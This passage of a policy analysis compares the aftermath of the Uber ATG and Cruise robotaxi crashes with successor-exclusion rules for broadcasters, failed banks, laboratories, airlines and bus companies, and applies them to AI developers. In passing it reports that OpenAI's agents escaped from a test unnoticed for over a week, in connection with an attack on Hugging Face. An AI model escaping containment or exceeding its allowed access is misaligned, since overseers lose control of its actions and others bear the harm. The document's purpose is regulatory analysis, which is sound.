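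The new leaders settled most of Cruise's disputes with the government. The company had offered the CPUC $75,000 in January 2024, and the commission approved a $112,500 settlement in June. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and the agency said two of the company's reports had left out the dragging. NHTSA's order also required a plan for better reporting and quarterly meetings, for two years with an optional third, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. In November Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a deferred prosecution, under which prosecutors drop a charge if a company keeps to the agreement's terms. The agreement was for three years, according to Claims Journal (2024). Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that officials took Cruise's prompt internal investigation and offer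 of cooperation into account.

These penalties total about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so losing the driverless permits was a far heavier punishment than the fines.

Cruise resumed testing slowly, starting with human drivers in Phoenix in April 2024. It then moved on to automated cars with safety drivers and expanded to Dallas and Houston. In September it announced a return to the San Francisco Bay Area with a handful of cars. The DMV's suspension had never stopped Cruise from testing in California with a driver on board, so this return was less of a restoration than it seems. Cruise had not recovered its California driverless permits when GM ended the programme.

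The new leaders won back some commercial trust. In August 2024 Uber agreed to offer Cruise's cars on its app from the following year. But on 10 December GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand in a crowded market. It bought out the other shareholders, merged Cruise's technical staff into its own work on driver assistance, and in February 2025 cut about half of Cruise's remaining employees, including Whitten.

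It is hard to know how much the accident contributed to GM's decision to stop funding Cruise. Cruise had already been losing billions of dollars, and it then went a year without paying passengers. New managers could cooperate with regulators and fix the company's reporting, but GM still decided whether to fund it. GM has since turned to privately owned cars, and plans to sell one in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road.

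The legal duties outlasted the robotaxi service. The basic term of the NHTSA order ended in September 2026, almost two years after GM gave up on robotaxis, and the prosecution agreement runs until late 2027.

### Comparing the two cases

| | Uber's ATG | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Software that failed to predict a pedestrian's path, an inattentive operator and weak supervision | Software that misread a collision and moved the car with a person underneath |
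| Concealment | None of the NTSB's findings concerns concealment by the company | Silence about the dragging in meetings, and a false report to NHTSA |
| Who left | The operator after the crash, and ATG's head at the sale | The chief executive, nine other leaders and about a quarter of the staff |
| Who kept a financial interest | Uber, ATG's employees and its investors, with 40% of Aurora between them | GM, which bought out the other shareholders |
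| Who approved the return | Pennsylvania and California, before the sale | Nobody approved a driverless return in California |
| Later safety record | Aurora reports no collision caused by its driverless lorries, over a short distance | No driverless passenger service after October 2023 to judge |

Two cases are too few to show that transferring control improves safety. Neither case includes a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and in both, the most specific repairs came before the change of owner or leader. ATG had revised its software and restored the second operator two years before Aurora took over. Cruise described its software fix in a recall report on 2 November 2023, more than two weeks before Vogt resigned.

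Aurora's record since then doesn't settle the matter either. In October 2025 it reported that its lorries had driven more than 100,000 miles without a human driver and without a collision it attributed to its own system. Americans drive very roughly 80 million miles for every death on the roads, so even a system much more dangerous than a human would probably have driven 100,000 miles without killing anyone. Cruise reported that its cars had driven more than five million miles before they first injured a pedestrian. Lorries on Texas motorways also face different hazards from robotaxis in San Francisco.

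The cases are better evidence about what a transfer requires. ATG regained its permission without a new owner, which counts against the idea that regulators will always insist on one. Cruise's new leaders were probably more useful, because part of the problem was that officials no longer believed the company. Engineers can fix braking software under the same executives, but an executive who left out the worst part of an accident will find it harder to persuade the same regulator that the next report is complete. Cruise's experience still doesn't show that new leaders are enough, because the DMV never decided whether the company could resume driverless operation.

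Both developers also had a rich parent company with another business. Uber could part with ATG and keep selling rides, and GM could close the robotaxi service and keep selling cars. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, so removing the AI business would leave their owners with very little. That would make a voluntary sale less likely and a disputed one more expensive.

Regulators also could not copy ATG's return to the road for an AI developer. A car driving a one-mile loop at 25 mph can do only limited damage, and bystanders can see whether it has left the route. By contrast, OpenAI's own staff took more than a week to notice that its agents had escaped from their test.

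## Do other industries require a successor to be independent of those responsible?

When Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, no public body had to check whether the new owner was independent of the old one. In several older industries, a regulator must make a similar check, or may at least bar certain people after a failure. Bank and aviation rules mostly exclude individuals who helped cause the failure. The rules for broadcasters, medical laboratories and bus companies can exclude a whole company, sometimes along with owners who did nothing wrong. None of these rules covers AI developers, and none requires a successor to be independent in every respect.

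### Broadcasting

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve any transfer of an American radio or television station's licence. It normally refuses to consider a sale while it is deciding whether the seller deserves to keep the licence. Lawyers call this the Jefferson Radio rule, after the federal appeals court decision in *Jefferson Radio Co. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (D.C. Cir. 1964).

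The case concerned Frink, who held a permit to build a station. In January 1961 the FCC received an application to transfer the permit to the Jefferson Radio Company, a new corporation that Frink owned jointly with Newman. Before the FCC acted on the application, questions arose about Frink's fitness to hold a licence. The FCC held a hearing and in September 1963 refused him a licence, which left him with nothing to transfer. The court upheld the FCC's decision.

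Frink would have owned half of the buyer, so the deal would have failed most tests of independence as well. But the rule stops a sale to any buyer, even a complete stranger. As the D.C. Circuit later described it, the seller must wait "until the Commission has determined that the licensee has not forfeited its broadcast authorization". Otherwise an owner who expected to lose a licence could sell the station at full price the week before the hearing, so the threat of losing the licence would not deter misconduct.

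The FCC has made exceptions. From 1978 its distress sale policy let a licensee facing a hearing sell to a minority-controlled buyer for at most 75% of the station's market value. The seller escaped the hearing, and the FCC avoided a long proceeding. In the 1980s the FCC also approved the sale of a group of Spanish-language television stations while their owner was fighting a charge of unlawful foreign control. It rejected a coalition's argument that Jefferson Radio forbade the owner to sell at full value.

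The exception most relevant to independence comes from bankruptcy. If a bankrupt broadcaster can't sell its licence, its creditors may lose their money because of misconduct they had no part in. In *Second Thursday* (1970), which involved a bankrupt company with stations in Nashville, the FCC set two conditions for allowing such a sale. The people accused of misconduct must have "no part in the proposed operations", and they must gain either nothing from the sale or "only a minor benefit" outweighed by the interests of innocent creditors. The FCC rejected the bankruptcy trustee's first request but granted it on reconsideration.

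The FCC applies the condition about money to indirect gains too. If a station's owner has personally guaranteed its bank loan and the sale pays off the bank, the FCC can treat the owner's release from that debt as a benefit, even if the owner receives no money from the sale. The bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, was based on a similar bargain, in which the owners leave and the money goes to those they harmed.

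A licence can also pass to a neutral receiver before it goes to a buyer. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1996) concerned KOLA, a California radio station whose licence had gone to a receiver, who then applied to assign it to Inland Empire Broadcasting. This arrangement removes the old owner from daily decisions at once and leaves more time to examine the buyer.

### Failed banks and their assets

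When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, usually takes it over and sells its loans, buildings and other property. Part 340 of the FDIC's rules prevents some people from buying. The text, in the eCFR's *Restrictions on Sale of Assets of a Failed Institution*, the government's online copy, excludes four main groups:

- officers and directors of a failed bank, or of its affiliates, who took part "in a material way" in transactions that caused it a substantial loss;
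- anyone whom a banking regulator has removed or banned from a failed bank by a final order;
- borrowers with a pattern of intentional or reckless defaults on debts to failed banks;
- people with convictions for certain financial crimes affecting a failed bank, if they or their associates also defaulted on a debt.

Officers and directors are excluded if the FDIC, or any other part of the federal government or a state government, has alleged in a judicial or administrative action that they broke banking law, followed unsafe practices or breached their duty to the bank, even if the government hasn't won the case. That is a low standard, but the consequence is also mild, since the person loses the chance to bid at one agency's sales and can carry on working.

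The definition of a loss narrows the rule. A "substantial loss" must be an overdue debt, an unpaid court judgment, a shortfall after foreclosure or a cancelled debt, each above about $100,000. In January 2025 the FDIC sued 17 former officers and directors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), accusing them of gross negligence and breach of duty. SVB's trouble came largely from bonds that had fallen in value, which doesn't obviously fit any of the four categories. On the text alone, the 17 might be free to bid until a court ordered them to pay and they didn't. To exclude them before then, the FDIC would have to rely on its separate power to turn away other buyers by policy.

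Part 340 also covers "associated persons". An individual's associates include a spouse, dependent children and other members of the household. A company's include anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of it, so one excluded person with a quarter of the shares can disqualify the company. Uber's 26% stake in Aurora could have disqualified Aurora if a comparable rule had applied to self-driving cars and Uber had been an excluded person. But a corporation doesn't become ineligible merely because its chief executive is an excluded banker.

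Every private buyer must certify, under penalty of perjury, that none of the restrictions applies. It must also certify that nobody has arranged the purchase so that an ineligible person can benefit, directly or indirectly. The FDIC (2015) put this into the regulation itself, after a comment on a related proposal urged stronger wording against people who buy on behalf of someone else ("straw purchasers"). The certificate shifts much of the checking to the buyer, who knows its own backers, and gives prosecutors a simple charge if the buyer lies.

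The restrictions don't apply to a transfer that settles a claim the FDIC has, or could have, against the recipient. This exception could matter a great deal after a negotiated exit, because a former director could receive some of the failed bank's property in a settlement even though the same director couldn't have bought it at auction.

### Who must leave a failing bank?

For large financial companies whose collapse could endanger the whole system, section 206 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the FDIC to ensure that "management responsible for the failed condition" and responsible directors leave. Shareholders receive nothing until every other claim is paid. An FDIC rule in the eCFR also bans asset sales to culpable insiders, in wording that closely follows Part 340. A separate section of the Act allows regulators to ban a senior executive or director from the industry for two years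 or more, but only after showing serious misconduct.

Regulators have never used this process, so the closest example is the FDIC's takeover of SVB under older banking law. Over a weekend in March 2023, the FDIC removed the senior managers and installed Tim Mayopoulos, a former chief executive of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, to run the temporary bank. It offered the rest of the staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay. Section 206 has no procedure for deciding which managers are "responsible", and an agency with only a weekend to act can't hold hearings. The agency is likely to remove the senior managers as a group and leave questions of personal fault for later lawsuits.

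Article 34 of the EU's 2014 bank resolution directive requires the resolution authority to replace a failing bank's directors and senior managers, whether or not they were to blame. The authority may keep some or all of them only if this is "necessary for the achievement of the resolution objectives", which include keeping essential services running and protecting depositors.

The failure of Spain's Banco Popular in June 2017 shows why a rule might apply regardless of blame. The EU's Single Resolution Board, acting under a regulation based on the same principle, sold the bank to Santander for one euro, and Santander put its own people in charge. Popular's chairman, Emilio Saracho, had arrived only that February, long after the bank had made many of the property loans that ruined it. If the rule had covered only those responsible, somebody would have had to decide how much he was to blame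 and how much his predecessor, who had served for many years, but Article 34 allowed the authority to replace the leaders without judging any of them.

### Medical laboratories and Theranos

The American law on medical laboratories is the bluntest of these rules. Under 42 U.S.C. § 263a(i)(3), nobody who has "owned or operated a laboratory which has had its certificate revoked" may own or operate another certified laboratory within two years of the revocation. The government doesn't need to show that an owner knew about the bad tests. The main exception is that the government may choose a lighter penalty for laboratories that send official test samples elsewhere for analysis.

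Theranos, a company that claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood, is the best-known case. Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) judged that deficiencies at its laboratory in Newark, California, put patients in immediate jeopardy. In July 2016 CMS announced it would revoke the laboratory's certificate and impose the two-year ban, which would have covered Elizabeth Holmes, the founder and chief executive. Theranos appealed, then closed its laboratories that autumn. Under a settlement in April 2017, CMS withdrew the revocation and cut the fine to $30,000, and Theranos promised not to own or operate a clinical laboratory for two years.

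The most famous use of the ban therefore ended in a promise that would last about as long as the ban itself. Holmes stayed on as chief executive until June 2018, when prosecutors charged her with fraud. The law could keep her out of patient testing, but it did not govern who ran a company that still employed engineers and raised money for a new device. A similar AI law would have to specify whether an excluded executive could keep leading research at a developer that had stopped offering models to the public.

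### Aviation certificates

An airline needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under section 119.39 (eCFR, *Issuing or denying a certificate*), the FAA may refuse an applicant whose own certificate was previously revoked. It may also refuse a new applicant if a proposed key manager, controller or substantial owner had a similar role at a carrier that lost its certificate, and that person "materially contributed to the circumstances causing revocation".

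The condition about contribution began as a compromise. Lambert (2020), in *Contributing to Crashes*, an article by an FAA enforcement lawyer writing in a personal capacity, traces it to the early 1960s. In 1962 the FAA's rules for some carriers let it reject anyone who had controlled a carrier with a revoked certificate, whatever that person had done. A 1963 rule for commercial operators limited the exclusion to people who had contributed materially. When the FAA revised its rules for small carriers in the 1970s, some in the industry still complained of a "life sentence" for managers. The FAA replied that it would decide case by case, with a past revocation as one factor among several.

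The 1986 decision *BG Aviation*, which Lambert describes, illustrates how far the FAA can look beyond an applicant's name. On 5 September 1984, the agency revoked the certificate of Aero Sport, a small carrier owned by two brothers. A week later, BG Aviation applied for a certificate. Its listed owners were the brothers' wives, who had no real experience of running an air carrier.

The judge upheld the FAA's refusal. He did not believe that the husbands would stay out of their wives' business, and he called BG Aviation a substitute for Aero Sport. The proposed director of maintenance was also a problem, because he had done that job at Aero Sport without the title and had been involved in 18 of the 29 instances of improper maintenance that led to the revocation.

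The judge added that he would have ruled the same way even if the families had been unrelated. BG Aviation planned to use Aero Sport's aircraft, employ its managers, adapt its manual and take over some of its contracts. Lambert points out that the regulation is about people's past conduct, and that the judge went beyond it by considering whether the new company would carry on as before. Lambert approves, because the rule exists to stop people from using a new company to escape a bad record. However, the ruling leaves an honest buyer of the same aircraft less certain how the rule would apply to it.

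The FAA extended the rule to aircraft repair stations in 2014, after a fatal crash in 2003. A propeller blade had broken after a faulty overhaul, and the chief inspector responsible had worked at another station whose certificate the FAA had revoked. The FAA's *In the matter of Elvin Ortiz* (2022) was the first decision to interpret "material contribution" under the extended rule. Ortiz owned a small Florida station, Arlet Aviation, and was both its accountable manager, with overall responsibility for the business, and its chief inspector. He had certified propeller overhauls although the station lacked the equipment for mandatory tests. When an inspector asked how he had done one of the tests, Ortiz said he didn't think it was required.

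The hearing officer compared the phrase to the "substantial factor" test in injury law, which applies when several people cause the same harm. The FAA must show on the balance of probabilities that a person's conduct helped to cause the revocation, but not that it was the only cause or that the person meant any harm. If the dispute is over the refusal of a certificate, the burden of proof shifts to the applicant. A finding against somebody doesn't rule out a future certificate, although the applicant is no longer entitled to one.

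Ortiz was an easy case because one man had both jobs and had signed the forms. The test would be harder to apply to the attack on Hugging Face, where the warnings and decisions were spread across several teams at OpenAI. But the test doesn't require a single culprit, so it could cover several managers who each missed a warning, if the missed warnings made a real difference.

### Bus companies that reopen under another name

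On 8 August 2008 a coach carrying 55 passengers from Houston to a religious festival in Missouri went through a bridge railing near Sherman, Texas, and 17 of them died. According to the NTSB's *Motorcoach Run-Off-the-Bridge and Rollover* (2009), the operator was Iguala BusMex. Its owner also owned Angel Tours, which ran buses from the same address. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had ordered Angel Tours to stop operating on 23 June because it had not submitted a plan to correct its safety violations. The agency received a plan the next day and rejected it as late and inadequate. On 27 July, 12 days before the crash, the owner applied for permission to operate as Iguala BusMex.

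The FMCSA found that the two companies had the same routes, customers, drivers and equipment. The day after the crash, it issued orders against both companies and their officers and directors, and a further order against the owner, Angel De La Torre, personally. It also stopped a third company, Liberty Charters and Tours, whose operating authority De La Torre had been using. Liberty later earned a satisfactory rating, but the agency still forbade it to deal with him or his companies.

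In response to the crash, the FMCSA's *Amendment to Agency Rules of Practice* (2012) created a procedure for dealing with "chameleon" or reincarnated carriers. The procedure is in section 386.73 of the federal rules on road transport, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Operations out of service and record consolidation proceedings (reincarnated carriers)* (2024). The agency can order a company to stop operating if someone is using it to escape an earlier company's orders, fines or bad safety record, and it is either "merely a continuation of the other" company or under the same ownership or control. It can also merge the two companies' records, so that the new one inherits the old one's violations.

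Officials may consider 13 factors when deciding whether a company is a continuation, including its owners, managers, drivers, vehicles, addresses, insurance and customers, the price paid for any assets, and the dates when one company closed and the other opened. An order takes effect after 21 days unless the company asks for a review, which normally suspends it. The company can use the review to show that the agency made a mistake, but it must file a separate petition to have the order lifted because the company has improved. Under another set of FMCSA rules, in the eCFR's *Definitions*, a common family relationship is one of the links that can connect two carriers. That link would have covered the wives in *BG Aviation*.

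It isn't clear that section 386.73 would have saved the passengers at Sherman. The NTSB found that the probable cause was a tyre that had run underinflated for a long time. Iguala BusMex was already breaking the law, since the FMCSA had not granted it authority to operate. A rule against reopening under a new name helps an agency refuse an application, but someone still has to stop companies that operate without authority.

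Nobody knows exactly how common the practice is. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, searched registration data for new companies that resembled older ones with a reason to hide, and found 759 such applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Of these suspicious applicants, 18% were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, GAO counted 217 deaths and 3,561 injuries in crashes involving these carriers from 2005 to 2010.

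These companies had matching details but were not proven evaders, and some may have been honest businesses that had bought a failed firm's premises or lorries. The FMCSA wrote that only "a small number" of carriers each year tried to avoid the rules by registering again. In an earlier study of coach companies, GAO had looked more closely and identified 20 likely cases, including one based in a church next door to the school that had housed its closed predecessor. The crash figures can't show that evasion itself caused the crashes, but they still support the idea that a company's record is some evidence of how safe a successor with the same people and equipment will be.

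### The exclusion rules compared

| Rule | Whom it excludes | Link to the failure | How long | Financial benefit allowed | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson Radio (broadcasting) | The licensee, as a seller | An open question about its right to the licence | Until the FCC decides | No sale proceeds in the meantime | The licensee, if it is applying; the FCC, if it wants to revoke |
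| Second Thursday (broadcasting) | Individuals accused of misconduct | An accusation is enough | No end date | None, or a minor one that creditors' interests outweigh | Whoever wants the exception |
| 12 CFR Part 340 (bank assets) | Culpable insiders, some defaulters and their associates, as buyers | For insiders, a finding or government allegation, plus a defined loss | No end date | None through a disguised purchase | The buyer must certify that it is eligible |
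| Dodd-Frank, section 206 (large financial companies) | Responsible managers and directors | Responsibility for the failed condition | Removal, with no set ban | Shareholders come last | The section sets no standard; the FDIC decides |
| Article 34 (EU banks) | Directors and senior managers, unless the authority needs them | None | Removal, with no set ban | Shareholders bear the first losses | The authority needs a reason to keep them |
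| 42 U.S.C. § 263a (laboratories) | Owners and operators | Having owned or operated the laboratory | Two years | No limit on income from a sale | CMS must present a case; the laboratory must then prove that it complied |
| 14 CFR 119.39 (airlines) | The old company; a new one with culpable managers or owners | None for the old company; material contribution for individuals | No fixed term, at the FAA's discretion | No limit | The applicant, if it contests a refusal |
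| 49 CFR 386.73 (bus and lorry companies) | The reopened or affiliated company | Continuity or common control, and an intent to evade | Until the agency lifts the order | No limit | The agency must justify its order; the company must identify an error |

Only the Second Thursday exception both bars the accused from taking part and sets a general limit on what they may gain. The other rules deal mainly with who runs or buys the business. Under section 119.39, for example, an owner who sold an airline after a revocation could keep the whole price and lend the buyer the money to pay it, as long as the loan didn't amount to control or substantial ownership.

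### Why some rules exclude a whole company

Jefferson Radio, the laboratory law, section 386.73 and the part of section 119.39 about carriers that have lost a certificate all restrict companies. They do so for different reasons, some of which fit an AI developer better than others.

The FCC wants to stop owners from selling a licence before the agency can revoke it. An executive at an AI developer would have a similar incentive to sell, since selling a large stake before an inquiry finished would leave them with little in the company to lose. The FCC can block a sale because the buyer needs its permission, but the federal government or a state would need a court order or a new law to freeze the sale of an AI developer. California has a right to advance notice of a change of control at OpenAI, which would give the state some time to seek an order.

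A freeze would also do far more damage to an AI developer than to a broadcaster. The FCC took two years and eight months to decide on Frink's transfer application. A radio frequency is as useful after such a delay as before, whereas an AI developer's best model would be obsolete and many of its researchers would have left. It would make more sense to let an urgent sale proceed and hold the sellers' proceeds until the inquiry had established who was responsible. This would preserve the deterrent without leaving the failed managers in charge during the inquiry.

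Bus companies and small airlines are easy to replace on paper. De La Torre needed only a form and a new name to try again, and the wives in *BG Aviation* applied within a week. A frontier AI developer can't reappear this way because it needs billions of dollars' worth of computing and hundreds of specialists. But a rule on reincarnation would be useful against a smaller group, which could leave with a copy of the model weights and rent enough computing power to run them, even if it couldn't train the next model.

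The FMCSA's 13-factor test would be much less useful for judging a genuine sale. After an honest purchase of OpenAI, the new owner would have the same models, staff, computing contracts, offices and customers, and so would a sham successor. Those similarities correspond to most of the 13 factors. The two successors would differ in the remaining factors, such as ownership, senior managers, the price and the purpose of the deal. An AI regulator that simply counted similarities would therefore become more suspicious the more successfully the business was transferred.

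The laboratory law excludes owners and operators because it is easier to establish who owned a laboratory than who knew that its results were wrong. The exclusion also gives owners a strong reason to ask whether the results are right. This is harsh but workable for a laboratory with one doctor and two investors. The regulations under the law treat anyone with any interest in a laboratory as an owner, except for holders of publicly traded shares. A comparable rule for a privately held AI developer would cover thousands of employees with stock, along with venture funds, a cloud provider and perhaps a charitable foundation. If the developer then listed its shares, the exception would exempt most of its investors, including some powerful ones. A sensible threshold would have to depend on votes and influence rather than on whether the shares are publicly traded.

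### Why others exclude only individuals

Part 340, section 206 and Article 34 let almost anyone take over a failed bank's business and focus instead on the people who ran it. The main reason is that depositors, borrowers and other innocent people need the business to survive, or at least need its assets to sell for a good price. Second Thursday reflects the same concern for creditors. AI developers also have customers who build products on their models and would suffer if the company closed. A developer's investors are less obviously innocent in the same sense, because a large shareholder with a veto might have a say in when the developer restarts a risky test, while a supplier with an unpaid invoice has none.

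The FDIC also loses little by excluding a few bankers, because hundreds of other institutions can bid for a loan. A frontier developer would have few possible buyers, which makes banning individuals more attractive than banning whole companies, since it excludes some managers without losing a bidder. The shortage of buyers also makes associated-person rules risky. If one culpable director owned a quarter of the only company able to take over safely, the regulator might do better to make the director sell those shares than to reject the company.

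The FAA adopted its test of contribution partly out of fairness, so that a mechanic or manager wouldn't suffer for someone else's violations. The same reason applies well to AI developers. Section 119.39 also protects junior staff, because it covers only key managers and people with control or substantial ownership. OpenAI's on-call employees may literally have contributed to the attack, but a comparable AI rule would apply to the managers above them. This would avoid a repeat of the Uber case, in which only the test car's operator was convicted.

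Part 340's lower standard, which requires only an allegation, would be harder to justify. California's suit against OpenAI names no individual defendants so far, but under a rule like Part 340, the state could bar an executive from bidding for OpenAI's assets by naming that person as a defendant. That may be acceptable for an auction, where the person loses only the chance to buy something, but an allegation is a poor basis for removing someone from a job, particularly when an elected politician makes it.

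The exception in Article 34 for managers whom the authority needs would probably be used often. Very few people know how to run a frontier training programme, and a regulator might need some of them to help secure every copy of a model. The regulator could keep them for a few months, with no authority to approve releases and no shares whose value depended on a quick restart. Without an end date, the exception could become a reason to keep everyone.

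Individual bans are also limited because they work best when the danger comes from a person's judgement, and this matters more for AI than for banking. A bank's new managers can reprice a portfolio of bad loans and wait for repayment, and an airline's can buy the missing test equipment. But the effects of an AI developer's mistakes may remain in a model's weights. Even a buyer with no connection to OpenAI would receive models with the same flawed training. The judge in *BG Aviation* treated the old aircraft and manual as signs that the old owners were still in charge. An AI developer's inherited technology could be dangerous even if the old owners had gone.

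## How can a regulator tell whether a buyer or spin-off is independent?

Competition authorities have the most practice at checking buyers. When a merger would leave too little competition, an authority may allow it on condition that the companies sell part of their business. The authority must also approve the buyer, because the sellers will compete with that buyer and would prefer a weak one. *Merger remedies*, guidance that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued in December 2025, describes how sellers may offer poor assets, try to sell to a weak buyer and let the business decline before the sale.

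Owners who have to sell an AI developer after a safety failure may be leaving the industry. The Department of Justice's 2020 manual on merger remedies notes that a seller in that position simply wants the highest offer. In a competition case this is reassuring, since the highest bidder probably expects to make the best use of the business. After a safety failure, the highest bid could come from the company that plans to release new models soonest, so a regulator can't rely on an auction to choose the buyer.

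Besides independence, both authorities require a buyer to have the money and skill to run the business and to intend to keep it going. Under the American manual, officials judge each buyer on its own merits and don't look for the best one. That approach would suit frontier AI, where a regulator might have only two or three bidders and would need to know whether any was acceptable.

### Four kinds of tie

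The CMA looks for any significant connection that could weaken a buyer's incentive to compete, such as shareholdings, large shareholders in common, shared directors, trade in both directions or continuing financial help. For an AI developer, a regulator could look for ownership, financial, personnel and technology links to those responsible for the failure.

| Tie | What the regulator needs to know | Where to look |
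|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Whether those responsible hold shares or votes in the successor, or rights to acquire them, and whether one investor owns a large part of both companies | Share registers, option agreements, convertible loans |
| Money | Whether they would gain from the successor's sales, or could call in a debt | The sale contract, loans, royalties, guarantees |
| People | Whether they, or people loyal to them, would direct, manage or advise the successor | Appointments, consultancy contracts, unvested shares |
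| Technology | Whether the successor needs their computing, software or licences, and whether they keep copies of the weights | Cloud contracts, licences, access logs, deletion records |

A tie to the successor can give those responsible for the failure influence over it, profit from it, or both. Uber's 26% stake in Aurora and its board seat gave it some of both. Other ties may give only one, such as a royalty that brings profit or an unpaid advisory role that brings influence. The Second Thursday exception in broadcasting limits both, so it is a better model for a safety rule than a test of control alone.

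Competition authorities are strictest about financial ties between seller and buyer. The Department of Justice's manual gives five reasons for opposing a loan from the seller to the buyer, and most apply to AI. The seller could keep partial control through the terms of the loan. If the buyer went bankrupt, the seller could also claim its assets, which for an AI developer could include the model weights. Regular contact about the debt could lead the two companies to share confidential information. A buyer that needs the seller's money may have failed to persuade a bank to lend to it. The fifth reason, that lender and borrower might compete less fiercely, matters little if the seller has left the industry. The manual does allow payment in stages, for example from an escrow account, where a neutral party holds the money until agreed conditions are met.

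American officials usually want a named buyer, a signed purchase agreement and every side agreement before they settle a case. But contracts show only the ties that the parties wrote down, so officials also look at what buyers say privately. In 2016 the health insurer Aetna proposed selling some of its business to a smaller insurer, Molina, so that a merger could go ahead. The judge read internal emails showing that Molina's executives and directors had doubted the company could manage the new business, and the very low price suggested that they had agreed because they had little to lose. The CMA likewise looks harder at a buyer's incentives when the buyer pays nothing or much less than market value. After a safety failure, a low price might also mean that the seller expects some benefit that isn't in the contract.

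### How well do required sales work?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares the review of American mergers with the Department of Justice, published a study in 2017 of what happened after 89 of its own merger orders from 2006 to 2012. For 50 of the orders, staff interviewed buyers, competitors and customers and collected sales figures. They sent questionnaires to the buyers in another 15, which concerned businesses such as supermarkets and funeral homes, and relied on existing information for the other 24, which concerned the drug industry. In the first 50 cases, they counted a remedy as a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within about two or three years.

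The FTC (2017) reported that more than 80% of the 50 orders it studied maintained or restored competition, including some where recovery took longer. Every sale of an ongoing business succeeded, compared with about 70% of sales of selected assets, such as a product line or a few factories.

The FTC was assessing its own work, and its staff didn't assign businesses to the two groups at random. Companies that could sell a whole business may have had simpler cases. *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, points out that the study period also excludes two later orders whose buyers went bankrupt within a year. One of these buyers was Haggen, a grocer with 18 shops that took on 146 more in 2015 so that Albertsons could buy Safeway. Haggen was independent of Albertsons, but it couldn't run the shops it had bought. Albertsons bought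 back some of them in the bankruptcy and acquired what remained of Haggen the following year.

Moss argues in *Fixing the Fix* (2024) that evidence of failed divestitures is growing and that current policy is inadequate. She also criticizes companies that take their preferred remedy to court after an agency rejects it, because the resulting remedies are likely to be weaker. An AI developer could do the same by coming to court with a friendly buyer already under contract, leaving the regulator to prove the buyer unsuitable. American agencies nevertheless continue to prefer sales to promises about conduct, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

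The study measured competition rather than safety, so a buyer that released dangerous products quickly and cheaply could have counted as a success. Its main comparison is still relevant to what a successor should receive. A buyer of a whole AI developer would get the safety staff, test records and monitoring tools along with the weights, while a buyer of the weights alone would have to replace all of these before it could judge the model. Selling the whole business is therefore most likely to leave the successor able to operate, but it also gives the regulator the most ties to examine, because the old managers, contracts and habits come with it.

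When a company sells less than a whole business, the CMA can require a "wrong pockets" clause, which lets the buyer claim further assets if the original package proves insufficient. For an AI developer, the clause could cover evaluation data and incident logs that the buyer didn't know existed. The CMA may also appoint a separate manager to protect the business until the sale.

### When the buyer inherits the seller's liabilities

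American courts have another way to judge whether a successor is really new. A company that buys another company's assets normally doesn't take on the seller's debts or liability for past harm. Courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take them on, the deal was effectively a merger, the parties meant to defraud creditors, or the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller.

States define continuation differently, but most courts look for the same shareholders and directors in both companies. In *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), California's Supreme Court found that the state's courts had imposed liability only when at least one of two conditions was met: the buyer had not paid enough to meet the creditors' claims, or some of the same people were officers, directors or shareholders of both companies. Courts have since generally required proof of inadequate payment.

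A spin-off given to the old shareholders for no payment would clearly risk being treated as a continuation under this doctrine. But a buyer can avoid being a continuation and still have strong ties to the people responsible for the failure. For example, it might have new shareholders and pay a fair price, but borrow half the money from the dismissed chief executive and retain him as a consultant.

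A buyer can also be liable without being a mere continuation of the seller. In one case, Mr Ray fell from a defective ladder. The company that made it had dissolved, and the buyer of its business was making the same ladders under the same name. The court held the buyer liable although it was not a mere continuation, partly because the sale had left Ray with nobody else to sue. Only a minority of states follow this "product line" rule, and it is uncertain how it applies to AI models. If a court applied it to one, a completely independent buyer could have to pay for harm that an old model had caused. A regulator therefore can't use liability as its test of independence, although a court's finding that the buyer is a continuation of the seller would be strong evidence that it isn't independent.

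Buyers usually protect themselves by making the seller promise to cover old claims. A strict competition lawyer might call that continuing financial help. It seems desirable for safety, because the people responsible would pay for the harm and gain nothing from the successor's sales. A regulator could let the seller put the money into escrow at the start, so the two companies wouldn't have to keep negotiating.

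### TikTok and the "operational relationship"

The American statute closest to a technology independence rule is the 2024 law on TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Congress acted because it feared foreign control, and it did not have to find that TikTok had caused an accident or that any manager had behaved badly. The law made it illegal for American companies to distribute or host the app unless ByteDance carried out a "qualified divestiture".

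The Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps* summarises the two conditions. The president must find that the sale ends control by a foreign adversary and that it prevents any continuing "operational relationship" between the American business and its former affiliates. Such a relationship includes cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos, or an agreement to share data. A sale could therefore transfer every share and still fail because the seller kept running the technology.

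President Trump postponed enforcement four times in 2025. The statute allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress (text at CounselStack). On 25 September, he issued an order, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (White House, 2025), which found that a proposed joint venture would qualify.

On control, the order relied on ByteDance's share falling below 20%, the level at which the Act presumes foreign control, and on the venture having a new board and majority-American ownership. On technology, it relied on the venture controlling the algorithm, the code and content decisions. An American company would store sensitive user data. "Trusted security partners" would monitor software updates and data flows, and oversee the retraining of every recommendation model that used American data.

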